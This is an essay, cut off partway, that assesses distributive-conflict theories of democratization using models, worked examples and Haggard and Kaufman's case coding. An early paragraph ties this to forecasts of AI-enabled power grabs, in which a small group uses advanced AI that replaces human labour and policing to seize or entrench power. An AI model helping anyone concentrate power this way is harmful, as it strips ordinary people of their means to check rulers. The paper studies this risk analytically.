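# How well distributive-conflict theories explain democratization, and what that means for forecasts of AI power grabs

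## The puzzle of why rulers give up power

Distributive-conflict theories explain changes of political regime as the result of a struggle between rich and poor over redistribution. The best-known versions come from Carles Boix and from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites concede democracy when the poor threaten revolt. The theories cover both transitions from authoritarian to democratic rule and reversions to authoritarian rule.

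In *Conquered or Granted* (2009), a history of how the vote spread, the political scientist Adam Przeworski asks why people who "monopolize political power" would ever share it, when sharing puts their own interests at risk. They control the army and the treasury, so on the face of it they can refuse, yet many agreed. In *Suffrage and Voting Secrecy in General Elections* (2010), he examined the first electoral rules of 181 countries (a few of them counted twice, because they lost and regained independence) and found 65 that restricted the vote. In places like these, some of those who already had the vote usually had to agree to extend it.

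One answer is that the excluded won the vote because those in power believed they might revolt, whether or not they ever did. Earl Grey told the British parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The rival answer is that elites granted the vote for their own reasons, with no revolt in sight. A more cynical possibility is that elites can extend the vote without sharing power. Przeworski cites a speaker in the Spanish parliament of 1889, who said that the universal suffrage Spain was about to adopt would change "nothing" in its political history. The crown kept its powers, and elites in many countries had ways to limit the effect of a wide franchise, such as public voting, which let landlords watch how their tenants voted.

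The answer matters to people who worry about advanced AI. If ordinary people forced rulers to share power, they could do so because rulers depended on their labour and taxes, soldiers might refuse to fire on them, and their crowds were too large to arrest. AI systems that did the work and the policing would weaken all of these sources of leverage at once. Some writers therefore forecast AI power grabs, in which a small group seizes or entrenches political power with the help of advanced AI, and they use distributive-conflict theories to explain why nobody could stop it. If elites often shared power for other reasons, the forecast needs a different argument, or at least an additional one.

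Scholars used class to explain democratization long before anyone modelled it as a game between rational players. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that wealth favours democracy, partly because it enlarges the middle class and moderates conflict between the upper and lower classes. Barrington Moore argued in 1966 that landlords who relied on coerced peasant labour pushed their countries towards dictatorship, while a strong urban bourgeoisie pushed towards democracy. In 1992, Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens identified the organized working class as the main force for democracy and large landowners as its most stubborn opponents. The newer theories keep many of these groups and add a calculation of who gains and who loses.

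### What the median earner gains from a tax

The calculation starts from Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). They wanted to explain why taxes and public spending had grown faster than national income in most countries with elected governments. They imagined a government whose only activity is to tax everyone's earnings at the same rate and pay out the money in equal shares.

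In a group of five people who earn 10, 20, 30, 50 and 140, the mean income is 50 and the median is 30. A flat 20 percent tax raises 50, so each person gets 10 back if the money is split equally.

| Earner | Income | Tax paid | Payment received | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Second | 20 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Median | 30 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Fourth | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
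| Richest | 140 | 28 | 10 | −18 |

Each person's net gain or loss equals the tax rate times the difference between the mean income and their own. The median earner gains 0.2 × (50 − 30) = 4. If the richest person's income rises to 240 and the other four incomes stay the same, the mean rises to 70, the same tax pays everyone 14, and the median earner's gain doubles to 8. In real income distributions, high earners also pull the mean above the median.

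Under majority rule with everyone voting, the median earner decides the tax rate. Poorer voters want higher taxes, so the two people poorer than her help her vote down any rate lower than the one she wants, and the two richer people help her vote down any higher rate.

So far the example proves too much. Nothing stops the median earner from taxing away everything and splitting it evenly, which no democracy does. Meltzer and Richard make the same complaint about an older idea, which they trace to Tocqueville, that a wider vote brings more redistribution. Their remedy is that people work less when taxes rise, and that voters know it. The median earner keeps raising the rate until one more step would cost her as much through the shrinking of everyone's earnings as it brings her in redistribution. In symbols, she stops where

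mean income − her income = t × (the fall in mean income per unit of extra tax),

with t for the tax rate.

Her preferred rate depends on how strongly people respond to the tax. Suppose, for simplicity, that earnings shrink in step with the tax, so that a tax of 10 percent cuts everyone's earnings by 10 percent. Her preferred rate is then (m − 1)/(2m − 1), where m is the ratio of mean to median income. With the original five incomes, m is 50/30 and she picks a tax of about 29 percent. If the richest person's income is 240, m is 70/30 and she picks about 36 percent. She never picks a rate above 50 percent, however far the mean rises above the median, because past that point the tax brings in less money.

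The same five-person example shows what the rich can lose by extending the vote. If only the three richest can vote, the middle voter among them earns 50, exactly the mean for all five. She gains nothing from redistribution, so she chooses a tax of zero. If the two poorest can also vote, the tax rises to 29 percent. The richest person then works less and earns 100 instead of 140. He pays about 29 of that in tax and gets about 10 back, so it is hard to see why he would vote to let the two poorest in.

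Meltzer and Richard did not ask why rulers give up power. They took the voting rule as given, and their formula works as well for a dictator as for a median voter. Their model economy also has no capital, no public goods, and no political issue except the tax. Boix, and Acemoglu and Robinson, tried to explain the voting rule itself, which raises a difficulty. In the example, raising the top income from 140 to 240 gives the poor more to gain from the vote and the richest person more to lose by it. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, the political scientists Haggard and Kaufman (2012) make this point about the whole family of theories. Inequality strengthens both the demand for democracy and the resistance to it, so the prediction depends on the theorist's other assumptions, such as how much repression costs or how easily the rich can move their wealth.

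### Which countries became democratic, and when

Testing such a theory against history requires a list of transitions to democracy and reversions from it. For recent decades, most cases come from the third wave, the spread of democracy that began in the mid-1970s. Haggard and Kaufman study the years from 1980 to 2000, when democracy reached middle-income countries in Latin America, Eastern Europe, and East and Southeast Asia, along with many poorer countries, including some in Africa. This period was unusual because dictators of the left and right, who could find a great power to back them during the Cold War, had much more trouble doing so as the Soviet Union declined and collapsed. Findings from these two decades may therefore not apply to periods with a different international balance of power.

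Scholars of the period mostly rely on two lists, and the people who made them had different ideas of what a democracy is.

The list known as CGV takes its name from Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*. It covers the years from 1946 to 2008 and gives every country a yes or a no. A country is a democracy if it passes all of these tests:

- Voters choose the chief executive, directly or through a body that they elected.
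- Voters elect the legislature.
- More than one party competes.
- Power has changed hands through an election under the same rules that brought the incumbent to office.

The last test is hard to apply when the ruling party has never lost an election. Botswana had held eight multiparty elections since independence in 1966, most analysts thought them free and fair, and the same party won every time. Nobody could know whether it would have left office if it had lost, so Cheibub and colleagues code Botswana as a dictatorship and flag this as a possible mistake. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, then lost and stepped down, so Japan counts as a democracy throughout. In Malaysia the ruling party missed an absolute majority in 1969, and the government closed parliament and rewrote the constitution. Malaysia therefore counts as a dictatorship, even in its earlier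 years of apparently normal elections.

The coding of a year can thus depend on what happened decades later. An elected leader who abolishes contested elections is also coded as a dictator from the day he took office, however fairly he won. The rules are clear, as Cheibub and colleagues intended, but they produce some odd dates.

Polity, the other list, goes back much further. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2013) describes how the dataset codes each state's exercise of authority every year, starting in 1800 for the older countries. Each country gets a score from −10 to +10, based on how competitive and open the selection of the chief executive is, how far other institutions constrain that executive, and how competitive and regulated political participation is. Constraints on the executive account for 7 of the 20 points in that range. Identifying transitions requires a cutoff,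 which is usually 6. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo 2016) uses this cutoff, counting a move from below 6 to 6 or more as a transition and a drop below 6 as a reversion.

Cheibub and colleagues see no good reason to draw the line at 6 rather than 5 or 7, and they note that very different combinations of component scores produce the same total. These criticisms are fair, but a scale registers when a government slowly becomes more or less constrained while elections go on as before, which a yes-or-no rule misses.

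The two methods classify most countries the same way. Polity scores correctly identify 87 percent of the cases coded as democracies in CGV and 93 percent of those coded as dictatorships. But this agreement partly reflects easy cases such as North Korea and Sweden. When Cheibub and colleagues exclude the cases at the two ends of the scale, the match for democracies falls to 65 percent. This disagreement matters because countries in the middle of the scale are the ones where a transition is most likely to be in dispute.

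The lists of transitions therefore agree much less than the lists of democracies. For 1980 to 2000, CGV has 65 transitions and Polity has 57. Haggard and Kaufman found that only 36 of the CGV transitions (55.4 percent) are also Polity transitions, even though they treated two codings within two years of each other as the same event. That leaves 29 transitions that only CGV has and 21 that only Polity has. The datasets agree even less on reversions. Haggard and colleagues list 9 that appear in both, 10 that appear only in CGV and 11 that appear only in Polity.

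Some of the disagreement is about timing. Mexico's transition is dated to 1997 in Polity and to 2000 in CGV, when an opposition candidate took the presidency, and Taiwan's is dated to 1992 or 1996. In other cases, the datasets disagree about whether a country democratized. Polity has a South African transition in 1992 and CGV has none, presumably because the African National Congress, in office since 1994, had not yet lost a national election. A researcher who uses only CGV therefore leaves out the end of apartheid. CGV also has Kenya becoming democratic in 1998, although Kenya's average Polity score from then to the end of the period was −2.

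So any estimate of the share of transitions with a given cause depends on whose list of transitions the author used. Even cases that appear on both lists can be doubtful. Both date El Salvador's transition to democracy to 1984, when death squads were still terrorizing the opposition, and Honduras's to 1982, under an elected government that stepped up the repression of social movements. Haggard and Kaufman doubted that several such cases were full democracies, but kept them to answer statistical studies that had used the same lists. They reported their results for CGV and Polity separately.

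## What Boix and Acemoglu and Robinson claim

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) imagine a country where a rich minority runs the government and the poor majority has no vote. Everyone in each group earns the same, and the government only taxes and redistributes, as in Meltzer and Richard's model. The rich want no tax, but the poor would vote for one, so the rich need a strong reason to let the poor vote.

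### Why paying the poor may not be enough

Suppose the country loses a war, and thousands of poor men come home with guns. The rich can see a revolution coming, and in the model a revolution takes everything they have. Their obvious response is to tax themselves and hand out the money so that they can stay in power.

The poor will take the money, but they also care about next year, when the soldiers will have gone back to work and the rich will have no reason to keep paying. The poor therefore have little reason to trust a promise of future payments, even if the rich mean it when they make it. The rich can get around this commitment problem by giving the poor the vote, because the poor then set next year's tax themselves.

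Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with J. R. Stephens, a leader of the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote in nineteenth-century Britain. Stephens described the vote as a means to a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. Workers who could frighten the government might have demanded these directly, but they could not have counted on getting them again the next year.

In this theory, democracy comes from a threat of revolt that is strong now but likely to fade. If the poor could rise up just as easily every year, the rich would have to keep paying them every year, and the poor would not need the vote. A permanently strong threat therefore leads to an autocracy that redistributes generously.

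Acemoglu and Robinson think that most threats fade because strikes cost the strikers their wages and people tire of protest. Wars, harvest failures and economic crises can give the poor a brief advantage. In an earlier version of the theory, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000), the trigger is a recession. When incomes are low, the poor lose less by stopping work to revolt, and the rich lose less by staging a coup. The paper cites Haggard and Kaufman's finding that Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines and several other countries became democratic during severe economic difficulties. That fits the theory, but a recession can also empty the treasury or turn the rich against each other, so the timing alone does not show that rulers feared the poor.

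The vote solves the commitment problem only if the rich cannot take it back as easily as they can stop a payment. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they can't, because people build organizations that depend on democracy and will fight to keep it. British Conservatives and Liberals, for example, began to organize as mass parties only after the reform of 1867, and their networks of clubs and organizers would have been useless without elections. Democracy may also give the majority more control over the army. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, yet coups ended democracy there in 1930, 1955 and 1976. But the theory requires only that a coup be harder than a tax cut, which was presumably true even in Argentina.

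### When the rich yield and when they repress

The rich can also use force. To work out when they would, Acemoglu and Robinson use a simple version of the model in which a threat arises only once. They also have a longer version, in which the game repeats forever, but the simple one contains most of the argument. It has these quantities:

- δ, the rich as a share of the population
- θ, the share of national income that the rich earn, which measures inequality
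- μ, the share of national income that a revolution destroys
- τ, the tax rate, and C(τ), the share of national income that the tax wastes
- p, the probability that the rich keep a promise to pay
- κ, the repression cost, which is the share of their income that the rich lose by using force

Before a revolution, the rich together earn a share θ of national income and the poor earn 1 − θ. A revolution destroys a share μ of that income and leaves the poor with the rest, 1 − μ. The poor therefore gain θ − μ by revolting, and they are a threat only if θ is larger than μ. In a fairly equal country, taking the income of the rich wouldn't make up for the damage.

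In a revolution, each person would rather stay at home and let others take the risks. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this problem away in their formal model by giving participants a private benefit. They agree that people's ability to organize varies a lot between countries, but they take that ability as given, though in practice it may determine whether there is any threat of revolution at all.

Under democracy the poor choose the tax as Meltzer and Richard's median earner does. In this model's notation, they stop raising it where

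C′(τ) = (θ − δ) / (1 − δ)

Here C′(τ) is the extra waste per unit of extra tax. The right-hand side is how far a poor person's income falls below the mean, as a share of the mean. It grows with inequality, and so does the tax. As a share of national income, the poor together gain

G = τ(θ − δ) − (1 − δ)C(τ),

which is the money that moves from the rich to the poor, minus the poor's part of the waste. If the rich merely promise this tax, the poor can expect only pG, because the rich may not pay.

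The rich can now see what it would take to prevent a revolution:

- If θ − μ is zero or less, there is no threat and they need not do anything.
- If θ − μ is above zero but no more than pG, a promise is enough.
- If θ − μ is more than pG but no more than G, the poor will settle for the vote but not for a promise.
- If θ − μ is more than G, the poor will revolt even if they get the vote.

Repression always works in the basic model, so the rich have to compare its cost with the cost of democracy. Democracy costs each rich person a share of income equal to

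L = [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / θ.

The top line is the money that the rich hand over plus their own part of the waste, and θ is what they earned to begin with. When a promise won't do, the rich democratize if κ is at least L and the poor would settle for the vote. Otherwise they repress. They may also repress when a promise would have been enough, if force is cheaper than paying. (Acemoglu and Robinson write these sums out in full. G and L are just short names for them.)

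In an extension of the model, repression sometimes fails, and when it does, a revolution follows. This risk makes the rich more reluctant to use force, but some still do, especially in very unequal countries, where they have the most to lose from democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson explain revolutions as cases in which the rich tried repression and it failed.

### Three countries that differ only in inequality

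Suppose that in each of three countries, the mean income is 100 and the rich are 10 percent of the population. A revolution would destroy 28 percent of national income, repression would cost the rich 30 percent of their income, and the rich keep their promises half the time. Let C(τ) be τ²/2, so that a tax of 20 percent wastes 2 percent of national income. The countries differ only in θ, the share of income that goes to the rich.

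| | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that the poor would choose | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| Poor person's income with no tax | 88.9 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| Poor person's income after a revolution | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Poor person's expected income if the rich promise the tax | 89.2 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Poor person's income under democracy | 89.5 | 80.2 | 65.4 |
| Rich person's income with no tax | 200 | 300 | 500 |
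| Rich person's income under democracy | 188 | 253 | 312 |
| Rich person's income under repression | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| What the rich do | Nothing | Democratize | Repress |

In the most equal country, a revolution would cut a poor person's income from 88.9 to 80, so nobody revolts. The poor would still like the vote, but they cannot credibly threaten a revolution to get it.

In the middle country, the poor prefer a revolution (80) to a promise (79), and democracy (80.2) to a revolution. The rich give the poor the vote because democracy would cost them 15.6 percent of their income, while repression would cost them 30 percent.

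In the most unequal country, democracy would cost the rich 37.5 percent of their income and repression would cost them 30 percent, so they repress. Democracy therefore arises only at the middle level of inequality, and a graph of the chance of a transition against inequality would look like an upside-down U.

In the most unequal country, though, the poor would get 65.4 under democracy and 80 from a revolution, so they would revolt even if they had the vote. The rich would have to repress them even if force cost far more than 30 percent. If a revolution destroyed 42 percent of national income instead of 28 percent, it would leave each poor person with 64.4, and the poor would settle for democracy. The rich would still repress, but only to avoid the tax, because they would keep 350 by repressing and 312 under democracy.

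The middle of the U is also narrow in this example. With the original numbers, the rich democratize only if they earn between about 29.0 and 30.3 percent of national income. If they earn 28.5 percent, a promise is enough, and if they earn 31 percent, the poor no longer settle for the vote. Other numbers would shift or stretch this range, but nothing in the theory guarantees that it is wide. It's hard to see how anyone could measure μ or p for a real autocracy, so although the theory gives the shape of the curve, a researcher can't say in advance where it peaks or which countries are in the middle.

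Acemoglu and Robinson nevertheless see the pattern in history. They suggest that Singapore has seen little pressure for democracy because its incomes are fairly equal. Rulers in Nicaragua, El Salvador, Rhodesia and South Africa used force to resist democracy for decades, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute partly to how much elites in such unequal countries stood to lose from it. They also suggest that repression may have been easier there because the rulers and the people they repressed belonged to different ethnic groups. Haggard and Kaufman call the book's case studies "illustrative at most", which seems right, because one can fit the model to almost any single country by adjusting its two unknown costs.

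### The same calculation in a democracy

After democratization, the rich can stage a coup and bring the tax back to zero. Like repression, a coup costs them a share of their income, φ, and is worth it if φ is below the same threshold, L.

But the poor can anticipate this and offer a lower tax. Now the poor have a commitment problem, because they will want the old tax back once the danger has passed. In the simple model, they keep their word with probability p. The most they can offer is no tax, so the rich stage a coup only if φ is less than (1 − p)L.

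Suppose the three countries above are all now democracies and a coup would cost the rich 15 percent of their income. Where θ is 0.2, democracy costs the rich only about 6 percent, so they accept it. Where θ is 0.3, democracy costs them 15.6 percent and a coup would just pay, but the poor can prevent one by offering to cut the tax from 22 percent to about 20.5 percent. Where θ is 0.5, a coup that costs less than 18.8 percent pays whatever the voters offer, so the rich overthrow the government.

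Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy like the one in the middle country "semiconsolidated". It survives because voters limit the redistribution they demand. They cite El Salvador, where parties representing the majority reportedly offered less redistribution in the 1990s for fear of provoking a coup. They also cite Chile as a case where concessions failed. Its socialist president, Salvador Allende, raised military pay by more than the pay of equivalent civilian grades, but the armed forces still overthrew him in 1973.

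These possibilities make the theory harder to test. A democracy may redistribute little because incomes are already equal, or because the poor fear what the rich would do. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 1999), an earlier draft of the paper on recessions, redistribution is highest in countries with intermediate inequality. Very equal countries have little reason to redistribute, and very unequal ones keep losing their democracies. So the theory does not imply that more unequal countries always tax more, though the median voter's formula alone suggests they do.

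A very unequal country may move in and out of democracy, because the poor have a lot to gain from it and the rich have a lot to gain from ending it. In the same draft, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest land reform and better schooling as a way out. Both are hard to reverse and make incomes more equal, so voters later want lower taxes and the rich have less reason to stage a coup. Costa Rica after 1948 and Venezuela after 1958 carried out such reforms and remained democratic. But the rich may stage a coup before a reform takes effect, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

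In this model, soldiers have no interests of their own, and the rich can use the army at a cost. Acemoglu and Robinson call this assumption a reasonable first pass, admit that real armies often have other aims, and leave the matter to future research. This is a large omission from a theory of coups, since soldiers carry them out.

### How Boix's version differs

Carles Boix published his version a little earlier, in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003). As Haggard and Kaufman summarize it, rich rulers again compare what they would lose through repression with what they would lose through redistribution, but Boix's account does not depend on the commitment problem.

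In Boix's account, the balance of power shifts when an outside shock weakens the rich or reveals that they are weaker than people thought. The poor then have more reason to challenge them, though they may have been strong enough to do so for years without knowing it. Information therefore has the role in Boix's theory that broken promises have in Acemoglu and Robinson's. As the poor organize in unions and parties, repression becomes harder, and at some point the rich prefer to compromise.

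Boix also stresses whether the rich can move their wealth. A factory owner or banker who can take his money abroad can accept democracy with some confidence that the poor won't tax him too heavily, because heavy taxes would drive the money away. A landowner can't move his fields, so he has more to fear from voters and more reason to repress. Boix therefore expects transitions to democracy to be most likely where inequality is low and wealth is mobile.

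Acemoglu and Robinson take much the same view of landowners. Land is easier to tax than capital, and political turmoil damages it less, because factories depend more than land does on people cooperating at work and in trade. Landowners may also rely on forced labour, which democracy would threaten. Acemoglu and Robinson add that the rich can make democracy safer for themselves by writing its rules. The constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship left to Chile under-represented the cities and protected the military's veto over elected governments. In South Africa, the African National Congress accepted constitutional protections for whites in return for a transition. In the model, such rules lower L and make repression less attractive. But if they protect the rich too much, the vote is worth little to the poor and will not prevent a revolution.

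The theories disagree about very equal autocracies. Boix argues that low inequality favors democracy because the rich have little to lose by it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor in such a country also have little to gain, so they may pose no threat that would make the rich democratize. Boix's theory therefore implies that a fairly equal country with plenty of mobile capital, like Singapore, should democratize easily, while Acemoglu and Robinson's implies that it may stay autocratic for a long time. As inequality rises, a transition becomes steadily less likely in Boix's theory, but first more likely and then less likely in Acemoglu and Robinson's.

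Both theories predict that the rich will use repression to prevent democracy where inequality is very high, and that if democracy arrives anyway, it will be fragile. Checking whether unequal democracies are more likely to break down would therefore test both theories, but a finding that equal autocracies rarely democratize would count against Boix and support Acemoglu and Robinson.

Both theories fit some dictatorships better than others. Boix defines a right-wing authoritarian regime as one in which excluding the poor from politics keeps an unequal economy in place. That describes El Salvador under its landowners quite well. It is less clear what either theory implies for the communist states of Eastern Europe, which had few rich property owners for voters to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson count these transitions in their favour because there was unrest at the time, but their theory also requires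 that the protesters wanted redistribution and that the rulers feared losing by it.

### Adding a middle class

Two groups are too few because they leave out the middle class, which Moore and Lipset considered central to the rise of democracy. In many countries, merchants, manufacturers and professionals were the first to demand the vote.

Boix therefore also worked out a version with three classes, as did Acemoglu and Robinson. In these versions, the middle class and the poor can jointly pressure the rich, who may then extend the vote in stages. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Britain follows this pattern: the middle classes demanded the vote first and the working classes later. Their quotations from historians suggest that the government passed the 1832 reform partly to win over the middle class, which left the workers without their most useful allies.

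A rising industrial class can also challenge landowners for power. As new manufacturers get rich, measured income inequality rises, and so does the number of wealthy people who want a share of power. A transition may follow with little action by the poor. A researcher could then find that inequality predicts democracy and still be wrong to conclude that the poor forced the rich to yield.

Even so, as Haggard and Kaufman point out, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory requires poorer groups to take part if the result is to be mass democracy, because only they are numerous enough. If a theory counted any struggle between wealthy groups as distributive conflict, it could explain almost any transition.

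### What history would have to show

In the model, the rich democratize to prevent a revolution, so the absence of a revolution is no evidence against the theory. A peaceful transition can also fit, because the rulers may have feared a threat that left no trace, but Acemoglu and Robinson expect visible unrest in most cases. They argue that rulers cannot tell whether a threat is real until people act together, and they point out that Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, made no concessions to his opponents until they organized strikes and demonstrations. If rulers usually gave up power while the poor were quiet, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

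A weak link between inequality and democracy would be less damaging. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the effect to change direction somewhere in the middle, and countries also differ in how much repression costs and how well the poor can organize. A strong link would not prove very much either, since inequality might work through some route that has nothing to do with fear of the poor. This is why it is worth checking the steps of the argument separately. Together, the theories rest on these premises:

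- Threats from below come before transitions. Poorer people mobilize, at least partly over redistribution, and the rulers yield because repression would cost them more than democracy.
- Inequality predicts transitions. According to Boix, they become rarer as inequality rises. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they are most common at intermediate levels.
- Democracy redistributes. Poor voters use their votes to get higher taxes, transfers or other policies that cost the rich money, or would do so if they were not afraid of a coup.
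- Elites overthrow democracies to stop redistribution. Reversions are more common in unequal countries, and the people behind them are the rich or soldiers acting for them.

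## How many transitions followed a threat from the poor

The first premise, that threats from below come before transitions, is the easiest to check, because strikes and mass demonstrations leave records. Haggard and Kaufman studied every transition on the CGV and Polity lists for 1980 to 2000 and found that a threat from below helped bring about a little over half of them. In many of those cases, however, the protesters were not poor or wanted something other than redistribution, or foreign governments and lenders were also pressing the rulers. Without the doubtful cases, the share is about a third.

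### Why they read every case

Researchers often test theories of democratization by running a regression on yearly data for each country to estimate whether transitions were more likely where, for example, inequality was higher. The data don't include the steps between inequality and democracy, so a link between the two would not show that rulers feared the poor. Threats from the poor may have caused many transitions even if the regression finds no link, because it averages those transitions together with ones that had other causes.

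The table also assigns each transition to a single year, which can lead a researcher to examine the wrong event. CGV dates Bangladesh's transition to 1986, when General Ershad, who had taken power in a coup, held a parliamentary election. Haggard and colleagues say he stage-managed it to give his rule a civilian face. His party won, and the country's Polity score that year was −6. The mass protests in Dhaka that brought democracy came four years later, and Ershad fell in December 1990 after also losing the army's support.

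Haggard and Kaufman checked, case by case, whether the steps a theory describes took place, a method called causal process observation. For each transition, they identified the decision by which the rulers gave way, such as resigning or agreeing to a free election. They then looked at who had mobilized beforehand, what those people wanted, and whether the threat they posed explained the decision. They wrote up each case with their reasons and sources, and counted how many fitted the theory.

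This is practical only because transitions are rare. The two lists together contain 86 distinct transitions, so two people could read about all of them. Covering every case also kept them from picking convenient examples.

### What they counted

Haggard and Kaufman classed a transition as a distributive-conflict transition if both of these things happened:

- Economically disadvantaged people, or parties, unions or other organizations that represented them, mobilized over redistribution and threatened to remove the rulers.
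- The rising cost of repressing them appears to have led the rulers to compromise or leave.

They usually judged the second condition by whether mass mobilization came before the rulers' retreat. They classified all other transitions as elite-led.

Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 meets both conditions. According to Haggard and colleagues, the unions had disagreed about whether to negotiate with the military government, but turned to all-out opposition during the economic crisis of 1981. General strikes and mass demonstrations forced out the military president, General Viola. His successor, General Galtieri, seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, partly to distract the public. Britain defeated him in June, and the protests resumed. The navy and air force then left the junta, and the army set up a caretaker government to negotiate elections with the opposition, including the unions.

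Losing the war presumably weakened the generals too, and the strikes may not have removed them without it. But the coding rule allows for other causes. In the later codebook, Haggard and colleagues require only that the threat from below be a significant cause.

The rule is also deliberately broad in other ways that favor the theory. A transition could count even if richer people were among the protesters, redistribution was only one of several demands, or the inequality was between ethnic groups or regions rather than classes. Riots, land seizures and armed insurgencies counted alongside strikes and demonstrations.

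The rule is fairly strict about potential threats. Haggard and Kaufman counted one only where people had recently mobilized on a large scale to demand democratic reforms. The poor are a potential threat in almost any dictatorship, as Acemoglu and Robinson say themselves, so counting every potential threat could make nearly every transition fit the theory. Haggard and Kaufman also argue that rulers who reform to head off a possible revolt decades away are making a different calculation from rulers already facing mass protests.

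### Just over half, or about a third

| | CGV | Polity |
|---|---|---|
| All transitions, 1980–2000 | 65 | 57 |
| Distributive-conflict transitions | 36 (55.4%) | 33 (57.9%) |
| Of these, ambiguous | 17 | 13 |
| Distributive-conflict transitions without the ambiguous ones | 19 (29.2%) | 20 (35.1%) |

The text of Haggard and Kaufman's article puts the last Polity figure at about 31 percent, but their tables give 35 percent, since taking 13 ambiguous cases from 33 leaves 20 of 57. The error makes the theory look slightly weaker than their coding implies, but it doesn't change the overall picture.

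Even on the most generous count, more than 40 percent of transitions took place with no threat from below, or with one that mattered only marginally. This is a serious problem for a theory in which rulers share power only because of such a threat.

Haggard and Kaufman found that distributive-conflict transitions made up a smaller share of the total when they counted only countries that reached a higher standard of democracy. The share fell to 47.9 percent when they raised the Polity cutoff from 6 to 7, and to 42.1 percent when they raised it to 8. This counts against one possible defense of the theory, that many elite-led transitions should be excluded because they did not produce real democracies.

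I expect some of that fall comes from the dates, though, because a higher cutoff can change which event counts as the transition. Haggard and colleagues class Romania's CGV transition of 1990 as a distributive-conflict transition and its Polity transition of 1996 as elite-led. They do the same with Nepal in 1990 and 1999. If protesters force an opening and the country reaches the higher cutoff only years later, the later step may well look like the work of elites, even though it might not have happened without the protests.

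The theory does better among the 36 transitions that are in both datasets. Two-thirds of them (24) are distributive-conflict transitions. But half of those are ambiguous, which leaves 12 clear cases, again a third of the 36: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Indonesia, Madagascar, Peru, the Philippines, Poland, South Korea, Sudan, Thailand and Uruguay.

Several of the clear cases had strong labour movements. Haggard and Kaufman note that workers with a long history of organizing joined or led the transitions in fairly industrialized countries such as Argentina, Brazil, Poland, South Africa and South Korea. In many poorer African countries, the parties and associations that represented the poor were too weak to restrain the elite. Haggard and Kaufman therefore suspect that distributive conflict leads to democracy only where poorer people can organize, and that inequality does not determine whether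 they can.

### Who protested, and what they wanted

A case could be ambiguous for one or more of three reasons. In 10 of the 17 ambiguous CGV cases, the protesters were mostly middle class or richer; in 9, it was unclear whether they wanted redistribution; and in 6, foreign pressure may have been decisive.

Niger, which became democratic in the early 1990s, is doubtful on all of them. After protests against the austerity programme that the International Monetary Fund demanded, its military ruler, General Ali Saibou, agreed to convene a National Conference, which took over as a transitional government and organized competitive elections. Haggard and Kaufman counted it as a distributive-conflict transition because people mobilized over economic grievances and the ruler gave way.

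But the opposition came mainly from a union confederation that represented Niger's 39,000 civil servants and a union of students and pupils, who made up about 6 percent of school-aged children. Both were defending what they already had against budget cuts, and the poor seem to have played little part. In a country as poor as Niger, a civil servant with a regular salary probably earned more than the mean, so in Meltzer and Richard's model he would vote against redistribution. Niger also depended on foreign donors, who were pressing for change.

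The protesters in Benin, Congo, Lesotho, Malawi and Mali were also mostly civil servants, students and other members of the urban middle class. These cases are weak evidence that rulers feared redistribution to the poor, but better evidence for the broader claim that rulers give way to people whose cooperation they need, since a government can't do much if its own employees stop work. Counting them all as elite-led, as the lowest estimates do, therefore goes too far if the question is whether pressure from outside the elite mattered at all.

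The former communist countries are hard to classify for a different reason. In Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine, large crowds from all classes demanded independence from the Soviet Union. Several regional specialists told Haggard and Kaufman that these movements were nationalist and did not belong in the distributive group. Haggard and Kaufman kept these cases in the group because the local populations were also in conflict with the Russians who lived among them. In some communist countries, protesters called for market reforms, which would probably make incomes less equal.

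Armenia is the hardest coding to defend. The main adversary of its nationalist movement was neighbouring Azerbaijan, and the main issue was control of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian enclave there. Haggard and colleagues write that redistributive grievances "did not appear to play any significant role", yet they count Armenia as a distributive-conflict transition. This contradicts their own rule, which requires at least some demand for redistribution.

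Other communist countries fit the rule much better. In Albania, more than 350,000 workers joined a general strike in May 1991 to demand a 50 percent pay rise, while peasants seized land and livestock. The communists had just won the first multiparty election, but the unrest left them unable to govern. They agreed to a new election in 1992 and lost it.

Haggard and Kaufman also left some doubtful cases unflagged. In Bangladesh in 1990, students led the protests, professionals and businessmen joined in, and political demands dominated. Thailand's 1992 transition is in the distributive group too, although the text of the 2012 article mentions it among cases where the rulers made concessions to other elites. The list of ambiguous cases therefore probably omits some that belong on it, as well as including some that don't.

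### Transitions in very unequal countries

Haggard and Kaufman also sorted developing countries into thirds by inequality, using three measures. The first is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income. The second is the share of manufacturing income that goes to capital owners. The third is the share of farmland in family farms, where a low share indicates high inequality. The table shows how many of the CGV transitions in each third were distributive-conflict transitions. It leaves out countries without data.

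| Measure | Low inequality | Medium inequality | High inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Capital's share of income | 4 of 9 (44%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Family farms | 12 of 23 (52%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

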